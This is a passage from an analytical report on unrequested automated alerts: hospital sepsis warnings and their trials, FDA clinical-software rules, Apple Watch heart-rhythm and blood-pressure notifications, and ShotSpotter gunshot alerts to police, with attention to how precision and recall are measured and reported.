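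Hospitals can reduce repeated alerts by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after one sounds. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced alerts, though most were still false. In the Boston data, however, it lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, almost to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and that muting then hides the later alert that would have mattered. A mute is safe only if whoever receives the first alert keeps watching the patient, and alert fatigue makes that less likely.

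Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The commentary attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Like the air traffic controllers described earlier, staff may have skipped alerts about problems they already knew of, so the low rate doesn't show that they ignored patients in danger. Epic defends its model in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* by saying that it flagged 27% fewer patients than an older scoring method, but this is the company's own analysis, and the older method may have been very noisy.

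At least one hospital decided in advance how accurate its sepsis alert had to be. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. Before introducing a replacement, the hospital set targets of 80% recall and false alerts for no more than about 7% of patients without sepsis. It then chose a threshold that kept false alerts under the limit but caught only 76% of cases. It was reasonable to give up a little recall to keep clinicians from ignoring the new alert too.

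### TREWS and the value of a quick response

Few researchers have studied whether sepsis alerts save lives. Of the 11 studies reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three went beyond accuracy to measure what happened after an alert system went into use. One of the three was about the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one hospital where TREWS replaced a simpler pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction.

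Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS in five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises their main result, from 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply a mortality of about 18% without prompt confirmation and 14% with it. If the quick response caused the entire difference, 30 prompt confirmations would save one life.

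Quick confirmation of the alerts may not have been why patients did better. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and may have been quickest when the signs of sepsis were clearest or the ward was calm. Those patients might have done better anyway. The bias could also run the other way, if staff hurried to the sickest patients, who were already more likely to die. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but could do so only for differences that were recorded.

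The comparison also included only patients TREWS had flagged, grouped by how soon somebody responded. The result is good evidence that ignoring a true alert is dangerous, but weaker evidence that installing the system saves lives. The comparison also leaves out any harm or wasted effort from false alerts.

Studies that compare a hospital before and after an alert system went live have a different weakness, because other things also change between the two periods. Cull and colleagues found that mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among flagged patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, but they call their study hypothesis-generating. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint about one health system, reports that 1.21% of all inpatients died in the four months after clinicians could see Epic's scores, compared with an expected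 1.82%.

That is a third fewer deaths from all causes. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, so to account for the whole drop, the alerts would have had to prevent roughly all the deaths involving sepsis. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in the kind of patients admitted or an error in the forecast of deaths.

Better-controlled comparisons have given smaller or mixed results. *Physician's Weekly* reports on nine hospitals that introduced an Epic sepsis tool, along with staff education and standard treatment orders. They showed no significant advantage over six hospitals that did not introduce these measures in completing the recommended set of tests and treatments. *Digital innovation in healthcare* reports that, after adjustment for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of three groups of English hospitals that introduced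 sepsis screening.

### A randomised trial of a simple rule

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance, not a clinician, decides who gets the alerts. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial, called SCREEN, on 45 wards in five hospitals. The alert used qSOFA rather than machine learning. qSOFA is a score that gives one point each for confusion, low blood pressure and fast breathing, and two points usually count as a warning.

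According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, every ward began with two months of masked alerts, which the computer recorded but staff could not see. This silent trial in effect let each ward serve as its own comparison once its alerts became visible. Five wards at a time, in random order, then switched to visible alerts every two months until all 45 had them. A visible alert went to the patient's nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

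*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, a news summary of the trial, reports results for 60,055 patients. After adjustment, those on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Within 12 hours of an alert, they were 30% more likely to have a blood test for lactate, which helps show how serious sepsis is, and more than twice as likely to have a doctor order intravenous fluids. These changes in care make it more plausible that the alerts themselves reduced mortality.

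The design still has a weakness, because wards only switched from masked alerts to visible ones, so most of the patients with visible alerts came later. The trial began in October 2019, and the hospitals turned some of the wards over to COVID-19 patients, as *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes. The two groups also differed in how often the rule flagged patients, at 14.6% when its alerts were visible and 17.6% when they were masked. Statistical adjustment can remove much of the effect of such changes, but perhaps not all of it.

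SCREEN is nevertheless the strongest evidence here that an unrequested medical alert can save lives, even though its rule is not very accurate. *Prehospital qSOFA* reports that the score misses two-thirds of patients with severe sepsis in emergency departments. The first Epic model missed about the same share at Michigan and also flagged about as many patients (18%), though the comparison is rough because the settings and definitions differ. Anyone judging SCREEN's rule by its recall would probably have rejected it.

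Several things could explain why such a crude rule did so well. A confused patient with low blood pressure and fast breathing needs a doctor whether or not the cause is sepsis, so some of the "false" alerts may have been useful. Requiring staff to acknowledge each alert may have mattered more than the rule that triggered it. The wards also had no electronic screening before, so staff had a good chance of learning something new from even a basic rule. A hospital that replaces one alert with a slightly better one should expect a smaller benefit.

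### Accuracy or outcomes

These results are relevant to a dispute over what hospitals and regulators should require before an alert goes into use. Some would require that the alert be accurate enough, which researchers can measure quickly and without risk to patients by running it without showing it to clinicians. Others would require evidence that patients do better when the alert is used.

The case for judging alerts by their accuracy is largely practical. SCREEN took two years and about 60,000 patients to test one rule. Epic released its second model in 2022, and the multicentre accuracy study appeared only in 2026, so a mortality trial of each new version would usually finish after the next version was released. An outcome trial also tests the alert together with the staff who respond to it, so a hospital with fewer nurses can't assume it will get the same result. It will still need local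 measurements to choose its threshold.

However, the benefit of an alert depends mostly on things that accuracy doesn't measure: whether the doctor already knew, whether anyone acted, and whether acting helped. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's second model, but the researchers who validated it say they did not design their study to measure its effect on mortality.

Regulators could reasonably ask for one outcome trial for each kind of alert and response, and for accuracy tests, with the alerts hidden from staff, in each hospital and after each update. This would be expensive, and an update could still change the benefit without changing the accuracy much. Measures that give results sooner, such as how quickly patients receive antibiotics, may help detect such a change. In a Thai trial that randomised groups of emergency patients, 68% of those with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour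 when doctors had alerts from a machine-learning system, compared with about 60% under usual care. This shows that the alerts changed what doctors did, though it doesn't prove that fewer patients died.

### Which software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts certain software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets that exemption.

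Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out four conditions. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or published guidelines.
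3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing what to do.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

A program that tells an oncologist that a drug is approved for a patient's confirmed diagnosis can meet all four conditions. She can read the diagnosis and the drug's label herself. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so software that informs patients directly, such as the watch notifications in the next section, can't use it.

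Faruq and Deoras list an alarm for sepsis or stroke among the functions that remain devices. Such an alarm fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. They base this on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A clinician with little time can't weigh other information properly, so she is more likely to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert sounded.

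Urgency alone can determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software. The agency says it does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains subject to regulation. The 2022 guidance treated urgency mainly as a failure of the third condition, while the new text treats it under the fourth. National Law Review notes that at least one passage still applies the old rule, possibly by oversight.

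The FDA's concern about excessive trust can apply even at a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts. People who ignore alerts can still assume that a patient without one doesn't have sepsis. When the alert misses 40% to 67% of cases, that assumption may be more dangerous than ignoring alerts.

The four conditions determine whether software needs the FDA's oversight, but they set no minimum precision or recall. They also don't treat software differently just because it alerts doctors unasked instead of answering their questions. If a doctor enters a stroke patient's scan findings and asks whether to transfer him to a specialist centre, the software that answers is also a device, because she has just as little time to check its advice as she would with an alert.

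## Heart and blood pressure notifications on the Apple Watch

An Apple Watch can notify its wearer that her pulse suggests atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Since September 2025 it can also notify her of possible high blood pressure, or hypertension. People with either condition often feel nothing, so they have no reason to ask about it. The FDA's exemption for clinical software covers only software for professionals, so Apple needed the agency's permission for both features and had to show how well they performed before releasing them.

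### Five irregular readings out of six

The watch shines green light into the wrist and detects each pulse from changes in the reflected light. Every two to four hours, if the wearer is still, it takes a one-minute reading of the intervals between heartbeats, and software labels the reading as irregular or not. According to the study report Apple filed with FDA (2018), after an irregular reading the software takes more readings as often as possible, at least 15 minutes apart. It notifies the wearer only if five out of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular. If two readings are normal before that happens, it starts over.

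In theory this rule removes nearly all false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly labels 5% of a healthy person's readings as irregular, and that each mistake is independent of the others. After one false reading, the chance that the next few will confirm it is:

0.05⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00003

That is about one in 33,000. If the software recognises 90% of readings taken during atrial fibrillation, and the episode lasts long enough, the same calculation gives a 92% chance of confirmation, so the rule would reduce recall very little.

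In practice the mistakes are not independent, because someone whose heart beats irregularly for another reason may set off one irregular reading after another. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* reproduces, compares the watch with an adhesive patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The patch showed atrial fibrillation during 66.6% of single irregular readings and 78.9% of full notifications. Repeating the readings helped, but much less than the calculation suggests. It also makes the watch miss short episodes, since five readings at least 15 minutes apart take an hour or more.

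According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, Fitbit's watches monitor the pulse more continuously than Apple's and require 30 minutes of irregular rhythm before notifying the wearer. About 1% of participants in Fitbit's large study received a notification, twice the proportion in Apple's, but Fitbit's participants were older. Among people aged 65 and over, the rates were similar, at 3.6% in Fitbit's study and 3.2% in Apple's.

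Users switch Apple's feature on once and cannot request an analysis afterwards. It has no oracle mode at all.

### Why 84% and 34% are both right

Stanford University and Apple tested the feature in the Apple Heart Study. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management (2021)*, by several heart-rhythm societies, reports that the study enrolled more than 419,000 people without known atrial fibrillation in eight months. Stanford Medicine (2019) reports that 0.52% of participants, or roughly 2,200 people, received a notification, and presents this as reassurance for anyone worried about too many alerts. The low share is partly reassuring, but the participants' average age was only 41 and they typically wore the watch for about four months, so a larger share of older people would receive an alert over several years.

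The societies' statement gives two figures for how often the notifications were right. When participants received a notification while wearing an ECG patch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time in 84% of cases. But of the 450 participants who wore a patch sent by post after their first notification, only 153 (34%) had atrial fibrillation at any point during the recording.

The two figures differ because atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, especially early on. The 84% is the share of notifications that were right at that moment, while the 34% is the share of people whose condition came back while they were wearing a patch. If all 450 first notifications had been right, but about two-thirds of those people had no further episode that week, the study would still have found 34%.

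A new user would most like to know how likely a first notification is to be correct, and neither figure measures that. The 84% is probably too high, because it comes from people whom the watch had already notified once, and atrial fibrillation is more common among them than among other users. The 34% is probably too low, because it counts every intermittent case that the patch missed as a false alarm. The true figure is presumably between the two. The 450 people were also only about a fifth of those notified, and the rest may have differed from them.

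The study provides less evidence about recall, because people who received no notification did not get a patch. The data Apple sent to the FDA on the smaller group give some indication. Of 226 people who had previously received a notification, 94 had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch for about a week. The watch correctly alerted about 45 of them that week, so it missed roughly half. Some of the episodes it missed may have been too short for the five-reading rule.

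### A missed target and five controls

The FDA received Apple's request on 9 August 2018 and granted it on 11 September, while the Apple Heart Study was still running. It used De Novo classification, which creates a new category for a device with no equivalent on the market.

Apple's main test measured the precision of single one-minute readings, which was 66.6%, below the target Apple had set in advance. (The FDA blacked out the target in the published summary.) The FDA granted the request anyway, citing the 78.9% precision of full notifications and the 41.6% of people whose later patch showed atrial fibrillation. It concluded that, on a large scale, the benefits of finding more cases outweighed the harm from false results and misunderstandings.

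This was defensible, since users never receive a message about a single reading. But the study plan set no target for full notifications, and the 78.9% came from only 57 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 89%. Apple calculated the 41.6% in an unplanned analysis. When the feature missed the numerical threshold, the FDA relied on a broader judgement of benefits and risks.

The order placed the feature in Class II, the category for devices that need "special controls". There are five:

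1. Clinical tests must show how the detection algorithm performs in expected conditions of use.
2. The developer must test and document the software and analyse its hazards.
3. Further tests must show that the device can recognise an adequate pulse signal.
4. User tests must show that people can operate it from the labelling alone, interpret its output correctly, and know when to seek medical care.
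5. The labelling must explain what the device measures, when it may perform poorly, how it did in clinical tests, and how to interpret a result.

These controls also apply to later devices of the same kind, and FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) added them to the federal regulations. The controls require developers to measure performance but set no minimum precision or recall.

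Apple later tested an updated version in people with and without a history of atrial fibrillation. Innolitics reports a recall of 88.6% (124 of 140 people) and a specificity of 99.3% (290 of 292). At these rates, if 1% of users had the condition, precision would be about 57%. Two more false alarms among the 292 would have reduced precision to about 40%, so a few hundred healthy participants are too few to estimate it well for a rare condition.

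### How Apple tested the blood pressure feature

Apple took another route with the hypertension notification. FDA (2025) cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, Viz HCM, which looks for signs of a heart muscle disease in hospital ECGs. Viz HCM is an oracle that clinicians run on demand, while Apple's feature monitors people at home for weeks and alerts them unprompted. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* defines this type of software as working from measurements taken during routine medical care. Apple listed the differences and argued that they raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the agency agreed that the devices were equivalent. Moving from answering clinicians to alerting the public does seem to raise new questions, though Apple did have to run a new clinical study on the people it meant to alert.

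The hypertension feature scores pulse signals over 30 days. One part of its model learned general patterns from unlabelled data on more than 86,000 people, and another learned to recognise hypertension from data on about 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. If the combined scores suggest hypertension, the feature notifies the user.

For the validation study, Apple recruited 2,229 adults who had never been diagnosed with hypertension. They wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. An average of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower one counted as hypertension. Among the 1,863 people who provided enough data, recall was 41.2% and specificity was 92.3%.

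PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, gives the feature's targets in its *Review Summary* (2026) as 30% recall and 90% specificity, and the feature beat both. If one user in ten had undiagnosed hypertension, a feature that only just met both targets would have a precision of 25%. Neither regulator's summary explains why these targets were the right ones.

Specificity was 95.3% among people with normal blood pressure, higher than among everyone without hypertension. A disproportionate share of the false alarms therefore went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but below the cutoff for hypertension, who might still benefit from having it checked.

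Repeated use produces more false alarms. Apple followed 187 people without hypertension through six separate 30-day periods, and 86.4% of them received no notification in any period, after adjustment for differences from the main study. If the periods had been independent, each with 92.3% specificity, only 62% would have received none. The same people evidently tend to trigger the feature again, and most of those who received a false alarm got it in the first month.

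The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. Apple may retrain the model, reduce the data it needs, or change the rule for sending a notification without a new application, provided tests show that each new version's performance does not fall below the first version's by more than an agreed margin. The public summary does not give the margin.

### What an alert means for different users

With the recall and specificity in the FDA's summary, 1,000 users of the blood pressure feature would receive these results at two base rates:

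| Users with undiagnosed hypertension | Right alerts | False alarms | Precision | Cases missed | Chance of hypertension without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 69 | 37% | 59 | 7% |
| 30% | 124 | 54 | 70% | 176 | 21% |

The validation study reported a precision of 70.9%, but 31.4% of its participants had hypertension. The same software would have much lower precision among young, healthy watch owners, because fewer of them have hypertension.

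Jordana Cohen and colleagues estimated what would happen across the United States in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* reports that they used a national health survey from 2017 to 2020. The 3,983 people in their sample represented 127 million adults, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. They estimated a precision of 69.1% overall, while 79% of people without an alert would not have hypertension. University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives estimates by group:

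| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

An alert changes the probability of hypertension far more than the absence of one does. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, written for family doctors, gives a likelihood ratio for each result. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate (0.412 ÷ 0.077). No alert multiplies them by 0.64 (0.588 ÷ 0.923). For people aged 60 and over, the probability of hypertension beforehand is 45%, or odds of 0.82. An alert raises the probability to 81% (odds of about 4.4), and no alert lowers it to 34% (odds of 0.52).

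These estimates assume that recall and specificity are the same for every group, which is probably wrong. In Apple's study, after statistical adjustment, recall among people under 60 was 0.69 times that among older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. If older people had a recall of 50% and a specificity of 86%, which would roughly fit those ratios, an alert would mean they had a 75% chance of hypertension instead of 81%.

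### Thin evidence for some groups

Apple's study found no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone after adjusting for age, weight and similar factors. But the estimates for some groups were very imprecise. For example, recall was 1.42 times as high among non-Asian participants as among Asian participants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35. That range includes both no difference and recall more than twice as high among non-Asian participants.

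Asian participants were younger and thinner on average, and the feature catches fewer cases in younger and thinner people. Apple's adjusted result therefore suggests that the sensor works about equally well across groups for people of similar age and build, but it doesn't show how many cases the feature misses among Asian users overall. This is especially relevant in Japan, where the regulator approved the feature in November 2025 based on the American study. The regulator did require Apple to work with medical societies so that users and doctors understand what the notification means.

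The evidence for the heart feature had a similar weakness. Of the 269 people in the study that Apple sent to the FDA, 239 were white and seven were Black. Apple separately tested the sensor on 1,124 people with a wide range of skin tones and found no clinically relevant difference, which makes it less likely that the feature works much worse on darker skin.

### False reassurance from silence

Apple chose high specificity over high recall. Suppose it had lowered the blood pressure feature's alert threshold until it caught 70% of cases with a specificity of 75%. If 10% of users had hypertension, 295 in every 1,000 users would receive an alert, and only 70 of those alerts would be correct. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, a study of a home ECG monitor, gives some idea of how less selective alerts perform. Of 3,820 older Japanese people with hypertension,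 1,700 received at least one "possible AF" notification in three months, and doctors confirmed atrial fibrillation in 220.

High specificity is a sensible choice if a missed case leaves the user no worse off than she would be without the watch. The break-even formula includes this assumption by setting the value of silence to zero. But a user who takes silence as a sign of good health may skip a blood pressure check that would have found her hypertension, leaving her worse off than she would be without the watch.

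The feature alerts 41.2% of people with undiagnosed hypertension and misses 58.8%. If every correct alert led to a diagnosis that the person would not otherwise have received, the lack of an alert would cancel that benefit only if it led 70% of the missed group to skip a check that would have found their condition. That seems unlikely. But many people ignore alerts, and others would have been diagnosed at their next appointment anyway. If only one correct alert in five led to an additional diagnosis, 14% would be enough.

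The University of Utah researchers and their colleagues worry about this. Guidelines recommend a blood pressure check every year for people over 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors, whether or not their watch has notified them. Someone over 60 who gets no alerts still has a one-in-three chance of having hypertension. The watch may also send no alert because it did not collect enough data, as happened with 83 of the 1,942 people in the table that Japan's regulator published.

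Apple responds in the labelling, which warns that "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." For the earlier heart feature, it also tested whether people understood such a warning. Of 37 participants, 36 indicated that a lack of notifications would not affect their medical decisions. That is encouraging, but they answered about an hour after reading the instructions. A user who has received no notifications for three years may feel differently, and people's stated intentions are weak evidence of whether they will book an appointment.

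Supporters can fairly answer that ordinary care also misses many cases. A cardiologist quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *New Apple Watch Ultra 3 makes early hypertension detection a priority* argues that a single measurement at a yearly visit is not very sensitive either. Cohen herself told MedTech Dive that people who receive an alert are meaningfully more likely to have hypertension. The two positions are compatible because one concerns people who receive an alert and the other concerns people who don't.

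### Unnecessary visits and what people do after an alert

False alarms can send healthy people to the doctor. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* says the feature was expected to notify about a million people in its first year. If Cohen and colleagues' estimate of its precision is right, about 310,000 of them would not have hypertension, and the number would be higher if watch owners are healthier than other adults. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* cites a 2020 case study in which atrial fibrillation notifications led to repeated and pointless visits to emergency rooms and clinics, and suggests that blood pressure alerts could have the same effect on some people.

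A false blood pressure alert should usually do less harm, however. The notification encourages the user to measure her blood pressure at home for seven days and consult her doctor. If the readings are normal, she has spent a week taking them and perhaps some money on a cuff. C in the break-even formula is then low compared with the benefit of finding high blood pressure, a leading cause of heart disease, so even the 37% precision in the first row of the table may be enough.

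A false atrial fibrillation alert is harder to disprove. A week of normal ECG recordings doesn't rule the condition out because it can come and go, which is also why the patches in the Apple Heart Study confirmed only 34% of cases. Follow-up also takes more of other people's time. *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* puts the number of smartwatches with pulse sensors at half a billion. If 0.52% of their wearers received a notification and each then wore a patch for a week, somebody would have to analyse about 18 million days of recordings.

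*Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults*, a study of Huawei watches, found that 10.5% of users received a hypertension risk alert, and that people with more alerts measured their blood pressure more often. The alerts may have prompted them to measure, but the study was cross-sectional, so people who were already worried or ill could have both measured more and received more alerts. Among users with hypertension, measurements became less frequent after the seventh alert, possibly because of alert fatigue, but most people who received any alert received only one.

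## Gunshot and weapon alerts sent to police

A false alert to the police mainly harms people who never agreed to the system and may not know it exists, whereas Apple Watch wearers turn on notifications themselves and bear most of the inconvenience when one is wrong. SoundThinking, a California company, sells American cities ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and sends officers a location. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that scans footage from school security cameras for guns.

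SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. City auditors found that about 9% of its alerts in Chicago led to evidence of a gun offence, and that 8% to 20% of its alerts in New York were confirmed as shootings. These figures can all be correct because none of them measures how often an alert is right.

### From a loud noise to a patrol car

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud, sudden sounds. Software locates each sound by comparing when, and from what direction, it reached several sensors, and filters out sounds that clearly aren't gunshots. An employee at one of two review centres then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either dismisses the sound or alerts the police. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds of the gunfire. Reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors detect, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report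 on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024).

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, reports that analysts at police district centres passed each alert to the emergency call centre, which sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress. Police rules warned the officers that one or more offenders might still be at the scene.

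Cities want these alerts because people who hear gunfire often don't report it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a 2016 study for the Brookings Institution, in which residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of shootings. But the study relied on ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts counted as shootings would have made residents look less likely to call than they were.

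### How SoundThinking arrives at 97%

The 97% figure depends on police departments reporting mistakes. When a department reports a possible error, SoundThinking reviews the case and decides whether there was an error. An error can be a false alert, a missed shooting, or a location wrong by more than 25 metres. If nobody reports a problem, the alert counts as correct.

SoundThinking hired a consultancy, Edgeworth Economics, to check the result. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reports 97.63% accuracy for 2022, when SoundThinking sent 270,367 alerts. False alerts made up 0.36%, or roughly 970. Edgeworth compared SoundThinking's records with its monthly reports to clients and recalculated the rates. Edgeworth did not describe any independent check of whether someone had fired a gun.

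In the earlier edition of its audit, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth Analytics tested whether a few uncommunicative clients had inflated the accuracy figure. Leaving out the clients who reported the fewest potential errors never lowered a year's accuracy below 96.65%. But all the clients may report too few errors, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal that. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether somebody fired a gun and left or a car backfired, so she has no error to report.

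New York's records suggest that many errors go uncounted. In June 2023, its police classed 47 of 940 alerts as unfounded, meaning officers found another cause, such as firecrackers. That is 5%, about 14 times the false-alert rate in Edgeworth's audit. If every month were the same, New York would have about 560 unfounded alerts a year, more than half the national total for 2022, although it receives only about 4% of the alerts. June may be worse than most months because people set off fireworks before the Fourth of July, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

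Counting every alert that draws no complaint as a success is even more generous than the click-based ratings of automated code comments, since those ratings excluded comments that got no response.

### What the auditors counted

The auditors checked whether officers found evidence at the scene. In Chicago, officers responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, and 4,556 responses produced evidence of a gun-related offence. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Press accounts sometimes confuse these percentages, as EFF (2021) did when it gave 9% as the share of the smaller total. Officers closed most of the other responses under a catch-all code for other police services.

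New York's categories show more clearly how much remains unknown. Police there count a shooting as confirmed if they find evidence such as a weapon, spent ammunition, video, a witness or a victim, or if someone also called 911 about it.

| Outcome, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |

ShotSpotter's precision that month was somewhere between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. SoundThinking counts nearly all such alerts as correct, while many critics count them as wrong. For example, a University of Michigan policy brief (2026) cites a finding that 89% of Chicago alerts led police to no gun-related crime as evidence that ShotSpotter adds to "false positive" reports.

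Precision could be lower than Chicago's 9%, because that figure includes illegal gun possession. If officers respond to a firework and find somebody carrying an illegal gun, the alert counts towards the 9%. According to EFF, Deborah Witzburg, then the city's deputy inspector general for public safety, said the report was not about the technology's accuracy.

### Whether missing evidence means a false alert

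SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues against reading the 9% as precision, because officers may arrive too late or have little time to search. The shooter may also pick up the casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. This objection is good, and it also applies to gunfire reported by telephone. It would help to know how often police find evidence after a 911 call about shots. If they rarely do, the low figures for ShotSpotter would mostly reflect how hard evidence is to find.

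SoundThinking also argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire, since it comes with a recording, a time and a place. The recording may well help an investigator, but an alert can't be proof of its own accuracy, because every alert would then count as correct.

Its third argument is that officers would stop relying on ShotSpotter if it kept sending them on pointless trips. The experiments on false alarms described earlier partly support this. But Chicago's rules called for an immediate dispatch after an alert, so officers would have kept going whether or not they trusted the system.

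To measure precision, researchers need another way of knowing whether a gun was fired. They could set off guns and fireworks at recorded times without telling the reviewers, or compare a random sample of alerts with video. A law review article, *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), argues that the company has largely skipped this kind of validation. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) disputes the claim that it has never published validation results. But SoundThinking's *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* answers that question about false alerts by citing a 0.5% rate from Edgeworth's audit, which relies on complaints. Independent measurement, discussed in a later section, matters particularly here because the seller decides which complaints count.

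### A contract that rewards extra alerts

New York did set a numerical standard. Its contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, excluding guns with silencers and small-calibre weapons. The city calculated the score for each borough as:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

ShotSpotter's score is the number of alerts sent divided by the total of alerts sent, shootings missed, and shootings wrongly dismissed. Unlike recall, it counts false alerts as successes. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, failed to detect 25 confirmed shootings, and wrongly dismissed five more, for a score of 105/135, or 78%. Another 165 alerts that month, all false, would have raised the score to 90%.

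A consistent measure would count only confirmed shootings, both those the system detected and those it missed. In the months the auditors sampled, at most 20% of alerts citywide were confirmed shootings. If that share applied in Manhattan, 21 of the 105 alerts there would have been confirmed shootings. With 30 others missed, recall would be about 41%. This is only a rough illustration, since it excludes real gunfire that left no evidence.

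The penalty for missing the target was small. If a borough fell short in at least two months of a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, or about 4% of its annual fees. Manhattan missed the target in eight months of 2022, though all five boroughs were above 90% in the first half of 2023.

SoundThinking describes the 90% as a guarantee of accuracy with significant financial penalties. In its response to Campaign Zero, the company says it is "absolutely false" that it isn't contractually liable for false alerts. Other contracts may treat false alerts differently, but New York's formula doesn't count them.

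The New York City Comptroller recommended a standard that accounted for unconfirmed alerts. The police replied that they were open to one, but that the auditors hadn't proposed a specific one. This complaint was fair because requiring a minimum share of confirmed shootings would make the company responsible for how well officers search. A limit on unfounded alerts would avoid that problem, though officers would have to record the causes of false alerts more consistently.

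The police also refused to delay renewing the contract until they had evaluated the system more thoroughly, arguing that losing the system could endanger the public. The New York City Comptroller's office later refused to register an extension, explaining in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that it broke the city's procurement rules. The office also repeated that the contract gave the company a reason to report too much.

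### What an alert adds to a 911 call

The benefit of an alert depends on whether the police would have learned of the shooting anyway. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call. So about one alert in 28 to New York's police concerned a confirmed shooting that nobody had called 911 to report. Some of the unconfirmed alerts presumably concerned real gunfire too, but officers could do little about it without a victim, witness or evidence.

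For shootings that people did report, the main benefits are speed and a more exact location. Officers reached the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. The police argue that the actual time saved is greater because callers may hesitate before calling. But the comparison also leaves out the 43 seconds that ShotSpotter took, on average, to send an alert.

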